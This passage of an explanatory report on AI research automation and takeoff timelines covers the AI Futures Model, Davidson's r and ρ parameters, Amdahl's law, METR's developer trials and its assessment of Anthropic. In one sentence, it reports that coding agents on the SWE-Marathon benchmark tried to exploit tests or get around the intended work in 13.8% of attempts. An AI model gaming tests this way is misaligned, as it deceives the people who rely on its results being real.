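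*Stage 1* ends when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives, so its length depends on how much effective compute an AC takes. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and coding uplift to the one based on time horizons. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, since an uplift of one means AI isn't helping. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and uplift at AC at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, AC arrives in May 2028. His overall median was earlier, in November 2027. The three methods gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging.

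*Stage 2* runs from AC to SAR, and people still choose the experiments at the start. In the model, human researchers vary in taste, and someone in the top tenth of a percent gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste moves up through this range as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. Average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once it surpasses the strongest. The stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if the AC already has good taste when it arrives, or if its taste improves quickly from there.

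*Stage 3* starts when AI can do all of AI research. Faster coding matters less and less, because the company can already build more experiments than it has the computing power to run. Most further acceleration has to come from better research taste. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress depends on getting more chips.

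The milestones for general ability, TED-AI and superintelligence, also belong to Stage 3. The model places them a certain distance beyond SAR on its scale of research skill, using the conversion that the project calls very rough. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this step. He points out that people who expect a long gap often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that mastery of other fields will follow, for instance because someone must first collect data in those fields. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce general superintelligence. This disagreement is about whether automating AI research leads to mastery of other fields, so better evidence about research speed can't settle it.

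Separating coding from taste is also a modeling choice. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, which treats AI research as one body of work that AI gradually takes over. With deliberately conservative assumptions, and with computing power and algorithms improving at the rates of early 2026, its median date for 99% automation was late 2032. In most simulations, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. On this view, very powerful AI doesn't depend on crossing AC and SAR as distinct thresholds. But a model that doesn't treat taste separately can't be used to estimate the time between them.

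AI progress has since outpaced both models. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the 1.7 estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027, and AI had typically reached the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The dates moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

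Discarding so many futures doesn't fix whatever made the model slow, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't settle on the cause. As a simpler check, they extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and this also gave SAR in the second half of 2027. If that trend holds, Stage 2 could be short even if AI's help with research grows no further. What happens after SAR depends much more on whether progress keeps accelerating.

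### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

The AI Futures Project summarises that question in one number, *b*. Uplift here means how much AI speeds up research on AI software, and *b* is the time one doubling of uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and progress accelerates, whereas if it is above 1, each doubling takes longer.

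If the first doubling takes 6 months and *b* = 0.7, the second takes 4.2 months, the third takes 2.9, and the first ten take about 19 months in total. Any number of further doublings would add less than a month, at least on paper, because each is shorter than the last. If *b* = 1.2 instead, the second doubling takes 7.2 months, the tenth takes two and a half years, and the first ten take about 13 years in total.

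But ten doublings is a lot, since it multiplies uplift about a thousandfold. In AI 2027, the speed-up rises from 25x at SAR to 2,000x at superintelligence, a little over six doublings. With the same 6-month start, six doublings take about 18 months at *b* = 0.7 and 5 years at *b* = 1.2. Reaching TED-AI should take fewer still. If general AI is close to SAR on this scale, a forecaster can expect a fairly short gap without believing that progress will accelerate.

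The takeoff forecast in AI 2027 corresponds to a *b* of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median case had a *b* of 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste. *b* was below 1 in 38% of simulations, and below 0.7 in the 17% mentioned earlier. The project had previously expected acceleration, but now considered it somewhat less likely than not.

The value of *b* depends on how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves, and how fast AI gets better at finding them. In the model's median case, each doubling of software efficiency means that a company needs about 24% more research effort to keep the same pace, but it improves AI's taste by only about 19%. The next doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 5% longer. It takes about four doublings of efficiency to double taste, and therefore uplift, and four delays of 5% come to about 20%, which gives a *b* of 1.2.

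The delay would disappear if taste improved by 24% with each doubling of efficiency instead of 19%, because *b* would then be exactly 1. This is a modest change, which raises the underlying rate by a little over a quarter. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same project and use the same equations, but Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI gains taste is 30% higher, a difference about as large as the change needed to turn slowing progress into steady progress.

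Nobody had measured this rate directly when the project chose it. The project looked at how quickly AI had moved from weak to top human performance in other skills, then assumed that research taste would improve similarly. It thinks this estimate accounts for most of the change from AI 2027's 0.7. The other input is how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does, which determines how much a given improvement within the human range helps.

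With a *b* of 1.2, progress in the model can slow down less than the arithmetic suggests, because *b* leaves out growth in computing power and any further help from better coding, both of which the model includes. With Lifland's settings, 43% of simulations went from AC to superintelligence within three years, although only 38% had a *b* below 1. So at least some simulations were fast even though taste alone would not have accelerated progress. But *b* also leaves out the limits on how good software can get, which would slow progress near the end.

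### Davidson's models and the parameter r

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought approaches the same question through economics. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Davidson and Tom Houlden then built a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The central parameter in this work is *r*, the number of times AI's research output doubles when the total research ever done doubles once.

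Suppose *r* is 2. To double AI's output again, the total research has to grow by a factor of about 1.41, so the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. But the AI workforce doing the work is now twice as productive. It finishes in 0.71 of the time, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, both the work and the workforce double and the pace of doublings stays constant. Below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce. In general *b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1), so each value of one parameter corresponds to a value of the other:

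| *b* | Matching *r* | Ten doublings, if the first takes 6 months | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 2.1 | 19 months | AI 2027's takeoff forecast |
| 0.89 | 1.2 | About 3 years | Davidson's estimate in early 2025 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | Dividing line |
| 1.2 | About 0.8 | 13 years | AI Futures Model, median case, taste alone |

The match is only approximate, because Davidson and Houlden count AI's output as a number of parallel workers and the AI Futures Project counts uplift. Davidson and Houlden also hold hardware fixed, while the AI Futures Model lets it grow. Davidson put *r* at 2 in 2022, so he too has become more cautious. He expects *r* to fall as software approaches its limits, which means an explosion could begin and then gradually stop. AI 2027 reports that in early 2025 he gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would fit three years of normal progress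 into one. Kokotajlo and Lifland were forecasting faster progress at the time.

Davidson disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland about what counts as an improvement. He mainly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. They prefer to measure how much *more* an old algorithm would need to match a new AI. That figure could be far larger, or even infinite, because some methods never reach certain abilities however long they run. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this, and they thought doubling was not enough. Their objection is reasonable, but improvements of this kind are also much harder to measure, so it gives more reason to widen the range for *r* than to pick a particular higher number.

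Others put *r* lower. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that it is probably near or below 1, because research also needs data and compute for experiments, and that if it starts above 1 it will soon fall. They expected an explosion to increase efficiency less than tenfold. Modellers also disagree about how much software efficiency can improve. Epoch AI's GATE model caps it by default at 10,000 times its present level, or about 13 doublings. Davidson's 2023 model set the cap at a trillion times, or about 40 doublings. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson discusses these limits with his colleague James Tillman, who doubts one of the very high estimates of how efficient AI could become. They also consider whether the most valuable algorithms might only work well at large scale, in which case an AI researcher with little compute for experiments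 would never discover them.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues included a much simpler "toy" model of Davidson's among their methods. If a software intelligence explosion happens, this model gives superintelligence in around a year, and so SAR at some point in 2027. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) similarly extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both results assume an explosion, so neither is evidence that one will happen. For a reader who gives an explosion even odds, "about a year" describes the faster half of the possible futures.

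In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson says METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The findings made him think the first link is much stronger than he had thought. They changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of experiment compute could still limit progress later. He now thinks the third is somewhat stronger, since part of the recent speed-up seemed to come from AI having become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He still regards an intelligence explosion as far from inevitable. One can therefore consistently expect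 a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and general AI only many years later.

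## How much does automating code speed up AI research?

Automating code speeds up AI research only to the extent that writing code was holding it back. Researchers still have to choose experiments and get the chips to run them. Until 2026, forecasters mostly had to guess how much these limits matter. They now have some measurements, though the most important ones come from a single company.

### Amdahl's law

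The simplest estimate uses a rule that goes back to the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 wanted to know how much faster a program could run on several processors. If a share *s* of the work goes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

- speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in a research project. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project goes 1.37 times faster. If AI makes coding instant, the project goes only 1.43 times faster, because the other 70% takes as long as before. The maximum speedup is 2 times if coding takes half the project's time, and 10 times if it takes 90%.

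Steve Newman, the programmer behind Writely and Scalyr, argued in 2025 that AI 2027, with its speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times, was a bet against Amdahl's law. In his example, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives people little or no help with the last 10. Those 10 are at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, however good AI is at everything else.

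One of the scenario's authors replied that the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) largely rules this out. An AI that does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster may be slightly worse than people at a few activities, but no more than that. Another participant in the exchange added that such an AI works 30 times faster even where it is no better than a person. In Newman's example, that raises the limit from 100 to 3,000.

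Newman accepted the technical point, but he still thought AI 2027 was wrong about the dates. Producing a better model also requires work that a typical machine-learning researcher doesn't do, such as collecting data and running enormous computing systems. He thought human researchers would need longer to build an AI that could do all of it than the 1.5 to 10 years that the scenario allowed after the superhuman coder. Amdahl's law is therefore mainly a reason to expect slow progress in the middle of the gap, when AI writes the code and people still do the rest.

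The law also assumes that people keep the same mix of work when part of it becomes much faster. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort might test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, which would speed up their research more than the law predicts. How much more depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Economists have a formula for this, and in debates about AI they mostly apply it to the shortage of computing power.

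### More researchers, same chips

Tom Davidson sets out the formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

- *Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *α* is the weight on compute. The parameter *ρ* measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so a company short of chips can add researchers instead. At *ρ* = 0 extra labour always helps, but by less and less. When *ρ* is negative, adding more of one input raises progress only up to a limit set by the other. At *ρ* = −1 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with compute as the part that AI can't speed up.

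If labour and compute have equal weight, compute stays at 1 and *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. *Y* then approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/*ρ*), which is 2 when *ρ* is −1 and 32 when *ρ* is −0.2.

| *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
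| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, research goes two or three times faster in every row, but with a thousand times the labour, the speedup ranges from 2 to 32 times. A forecaster can therefore estimate the effect of automated coding without knowing *ρ* very well, but needs a good estimate of *ρ* to predict what happens once AI does all the research.

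Epoch AI based its value of *ρ*, −0.4, on Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of how easily American factories substitute between labour and capital. Using that value, it argued that a software intelligence explosion could end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reports that estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

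He doubts that any of these figures apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero because firms find new ways of working when one input becomes abundant, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.

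The main dispute is whether more efficient algorithms let researchers run more of the experiments that matter on the same chips. Davidson argues that research needs experiments, and that an algorithm twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and that these don't take any less compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that this argument doesn't fit the past ten years. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so companies have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

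The low values of *ρ* also have odd consequences. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so at *ρ* = −0.5 unlimited compute would make a fixed staff's research only four times faster. This limit would apply even to an AI company that replaced an abacus, its only computer, with modern chips.

Davidson's own range for *ρ* is −0.2 to 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible given how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He thinks the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, which is hard to reconcile with the threefold difference in the table at 1,000. Allowing for these bottlenecks, he gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

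### Estimating *ρ* from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated *ρ* from the behaviour of AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company shifts heavily from staff to compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. On this test they were very good substitutes, with a *ρ* of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling on the speedup.

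Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Computing power has become far cheaper, but each of these experiments has become more expensive. With the same 27 observations, labour and experiments now looked like almost perfect complements, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. The estimate was slightly outside the range the economic model allows, but the difference was not statistically significant.

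We can't tell from the data which of these two answers is right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though the second estimate is about that number.

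More data of the same kind might not help much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research effort and compute have grown together, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips. Epoch AI adds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes separating the effects of effort and compute deliberately, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Until somebody runs such experiments, the value of *ρ* will remain mostly a matter of judgment.

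### Measuring the effect on programmers

The most careful evidence about coding itself comes from two randomised trials that METR (2026) ran with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

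The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures a poor guide to the real effect, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing. A growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour, a third of what the first trial had paid. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these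 developers up by early 2026, but that the trial provides very little evidence of how much.

Surveys don't have this selection problem, but they depend on people's own estimates, and participants in the first trial were wrong about the direction of the effect. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made them about 3 times faster but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

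Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

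The speedup can also be estimated from how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the rest of the job goes no faster, and *ρ* between coding and the rest is 0, then research output per person has risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

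The uplift stays between roughly 2.7 and 3.1 even if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than that. If they are poor substitutes, researchers will have moved most of their time to other work, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times faster for them to produce so much code. If they are very good substitutes, researchers will now spend nearly all their time on code, and AI only needs to have made coding about 4 times faster.

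The same figure is evidence against the strictest reading of Amdahl's law. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most have doubled the time left for the other work, so they would have needed at most twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so either they have found new uses for code now that it's easier to produce, or much of the new code has little value.

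Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which allows for AI helping less with the most important code.

An uplift of 2.5 in research labour produces a smaller uplift in AI progress. Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that engineers working 1.6 times faster raised the overall pace of progress by only 15% to 20%. Some of the gain is lost at each stage, because engineering is part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress alongside bigger training runs and more data.

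### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts instead with the pace of progress itself. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

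Their main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

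The figure of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

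The answer also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in 2026, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data are hard to reconcile with that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of pace, and found that progress was about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. dprkay also notes that 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a cause, and that one of them thought it was the biggest.

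The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that reasoning models, rather than coding agents, may explain the recent speedup in Anthropic's models. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced them. Anthropic's models didn't show a very similar change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

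This theory fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 but conflicts with its view that AI is the main cause now. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration, the acceleration should grow as the AI improves.

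Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Both figures are based on Anthropic's data, so their closeness shows that METR and Anthropic interpret the data similarly, but does little to confirm that the data are right.

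### Why 1.7 times faster progress takes far more than 1.7 times the labour

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Adding this to the original speed of 1 gives the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. This may be lower than the speedups programmers report for their own work, but it measures the speed of overall progress, which is much harder to increase.

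Suppose better algorithms supply 60% of AI progress and bigger training runs supply the other 40%, which faster research doesn't affect. For the total rate of progress to rise from 1 to 1.7, the contribution from algorithms must rise from 0.6 to 1.3, so algorithms must improve about 2.2 times as fast. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute for experiments, which AI's help with research doesn't increase. If labour and compute carry equal weight and *ρ* is 0, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2.2 times as fast takes about 4.7 times the labour.

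With a *ρ* of −0.4 it takes nearly 7 times the labour, and with a *ρ* of −1 no amount is enough, because the ceiling is 2. So if METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, compute must be a looser limit than the most pessimistic values of *ρ* imply, unless algorithms supply more than about 70% of progress or Anthropic's experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

Cotra does a similar calculation for a full doubling of progress. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which takes 4 to 9 times the labour. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic can't hire people any faster to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months of this, the uplift might now be about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

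An uplift of 10 in this sense helps more than having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on this uplift growing further as AI improves.

Her figure is four times Kwa's estimate from July. Some of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's models improved between the spring and the autumn, and Kwa counted only help with code. But Cotra infers her figure from benchmark scores, and METR says the link between those scores and broader ability is uncertain. If AI has also become easier to improve, as Davidson suspects, the same progress needs less labour, and 10 is too high.

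Whether the acceleration can compound depends on the limits described earlier. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. The analysis behind this finding would be some of the best evidence yet about *ρ*, but Anthropic redacted it too.

### Can AI do the research on its own?

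Even a large uplift doesn't mean that AI can replace researchers, because they may be supplying the judgment it lacks. Kwa notes that in April 2026 Anthropic said AI was speeding up its work mostly by carrying out the engineering, and less by helping with research judgment.

In the autumn, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at the company described "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon. Anthropic has also shared a graph of the automation of its research tasks over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected a SAR in late 2027, even without further speed-up from automation.

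## Would an AI that can do all coding also be good at other work?

If skill at coding carries over to other work, AI will soon supply the judgment that human researchers still provide, along with much else that general AI requires. If it doesn't, a company could automate all its programming and still be far from general AI. So far, AI has improved fastest at work whose results a computer can check, especially coding.

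### Why code suits AI

A program either passes its tests or fails them, and running the tests takes very little compute. In his post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this helps both during training and on the job. The AI company can train a model by having it attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. The finished model can then use the tests to find and fix its own mistakes.

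In many other kinds of work, an AI can get feedback during training but can't test its own work on the job. Senior lawyers could mark thousands of practice contracts for an AI company, but an AI drafting a real contract can't run it to see whether it would hold up in court. Greenblatt thinks AI's performance drops most between tasks it can check for itself and tasks that only its developers can check. He thinks it drops much less between those and tasks that even developers struggle to check. If he is right, paying experts to mark an AI's practice work in law or accountancy would help, but it would not make those fields as easy for AI as code.

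According to the "verifier's rule" that Wei proposed in 2025, cited in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb, since verifiability has no unit, and even in software a test captures only part of what people want. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that an automatic grader had accepted, and would have rejected many of them. As of June 2026, AI had not mastered even all the software work that a computer can check. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading coding agents on 20 very long tasks in software and related fields. The agents solved fewer than 30% of them, and in 13.8% of attempts they tried to exploit the test or get around the intended work.

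### What Greenblatt's experiments found

Greenblatt wrote a program that coordinates several AI agents. He used it for the two large software projects described earlier and tried much the same setup on other kinds of work.

| Task | Progress, in human working time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two large software projects | 3 to 12 months | Low code quality, poor priorities |
| An AI research problem that others had already optimised heavily | A few days to a bit over a week | Finding good ideas and choosing between them |
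| Small, fairly well-specified AI safety projects | A day to a few weeks | Poor taste and judgment |

In one of the software projects, the AI matched or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but its version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, it seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

The AI research problem was also easy to check, yet the AI made far less progress on it. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and wasted more time waiting for experiments to finish. Automatic checks seem to help most when many small steps lead to the goal, and much less when the next step requires a new idea. On the safety projects, Greenblatt often made up for the AI's poor judgment by having it work far more thoroughly, which meant a lot of low-value work.

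He didn't disclose the exact tasks, so nobody can repeat the trials. A commenter on Redwood Research's post also questioned how to count months of work. If an unlimited supply of people could each work on a project for only a few hours, many easily checked projects would still get done, because each newcomer could see from the tests what remained to fix. On this view, the AI did many short tasks rather than one long one. That makes the software no less useful, but it is weaker evidence that AI can do work in which one person has to understand the whole.

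Greenblatt also suggests why taste and judgment are improving more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. He thinks AI gets its taste partly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The rest comes from reinforcement learning in a particular field and doesn't carry over well to others. He estimates that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, an AI company could train a model to master every kind of coding and barely improve its judgment in medicine or management. But he expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026, which could reduce the problem.

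### Which parts of AI research can AI check?

AI research is the field where carry-over from coding matters most, because an AI that mastered it might find out how to do everything else. Greenblatt sorts its parts roughly like this:

| Part of AI research | Can AI check the result cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification | Yes, by comparing it at small scale with a slower version known to be correct |
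| Building straightforward internal tools | Yes |
| Testing prompts and ways of organising AI agents | Yes, where a good, cheap benchmark exists |
| Building practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Unclear, since flaws are hard to spot and may or may not do much harm |
| Collecting and processing data | Unclear |
| Optimising a full-scale training run | Often not, because checking takes expensive experiments |
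| Coming up with ideas, setting up experiments and interpreting results | Often not, because it takes taste |

Little of the research that AI companies do now falls clearly into the first three rows. Greenblatt would therefore expect an AI that was superb only at the tasks in those rows to speed up research moderately before something else limited it. He isn't confident about this, because much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research. An AI with the taste of a middling engineer could speed up that research a lot if it worked fast enough and people supplied the ideas.

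Full automation would also require an AI to match the best human experts' research taste, meaning it would have to learn as much as they do from each expensive experiment. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress. By November, the AI Futures Project's straight-line extrapolation of research taste put a Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. Some of the difference comes from new evidence, but some may come from what researchers can measure. The early results on taste that impressed the project came from tasks with checkable answers, and AI may be improving faster on those than on decisions that take months to prove right or wrong.

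### How uneven is AI across fields?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares AI's progress in different kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Its figures are out of date, but they show how much AI's abilities differed between fields in mid-2025.

| Field | Task length at a 50% success rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
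| Software, competition maths and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful, as long videos were hardly harder than short ones | – |

Computer use was about two years behind software, but it was improving at a similar rate. If every field behaved like that, automated coding would arrive a few years before the rest. If they behaved like self-driving, the gap would be much longer. METR warned that it had almost no other fields with short time horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up. It also noted that benchmarks nearly always take little effort to score, which makes them easy to train on, and that they mostly leave out the key skills of management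 and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

The newer measurements cover fewer fields. METR's tasks still come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results above 16 hours are unreliable. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Models have kept improving at computer use. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

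AI progress has also sped up unevenly. Epoch AI compared four measures in April 2026 and found faster progress on three: its general index, METR's time horizon and a combined index of maths benchmarks. On these three, reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as earlier models had. All three concentrate on programming and maths, and Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

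The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though it also involves writing code. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. One possible reason for the result, according to Epoch AI, is that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The limit on attempts also removes much of the benefit of testing and fixing code, so the result fits Greenblatt's view that being able to check one's own work matters a great deal. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

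### Famous proofs and simple pictures

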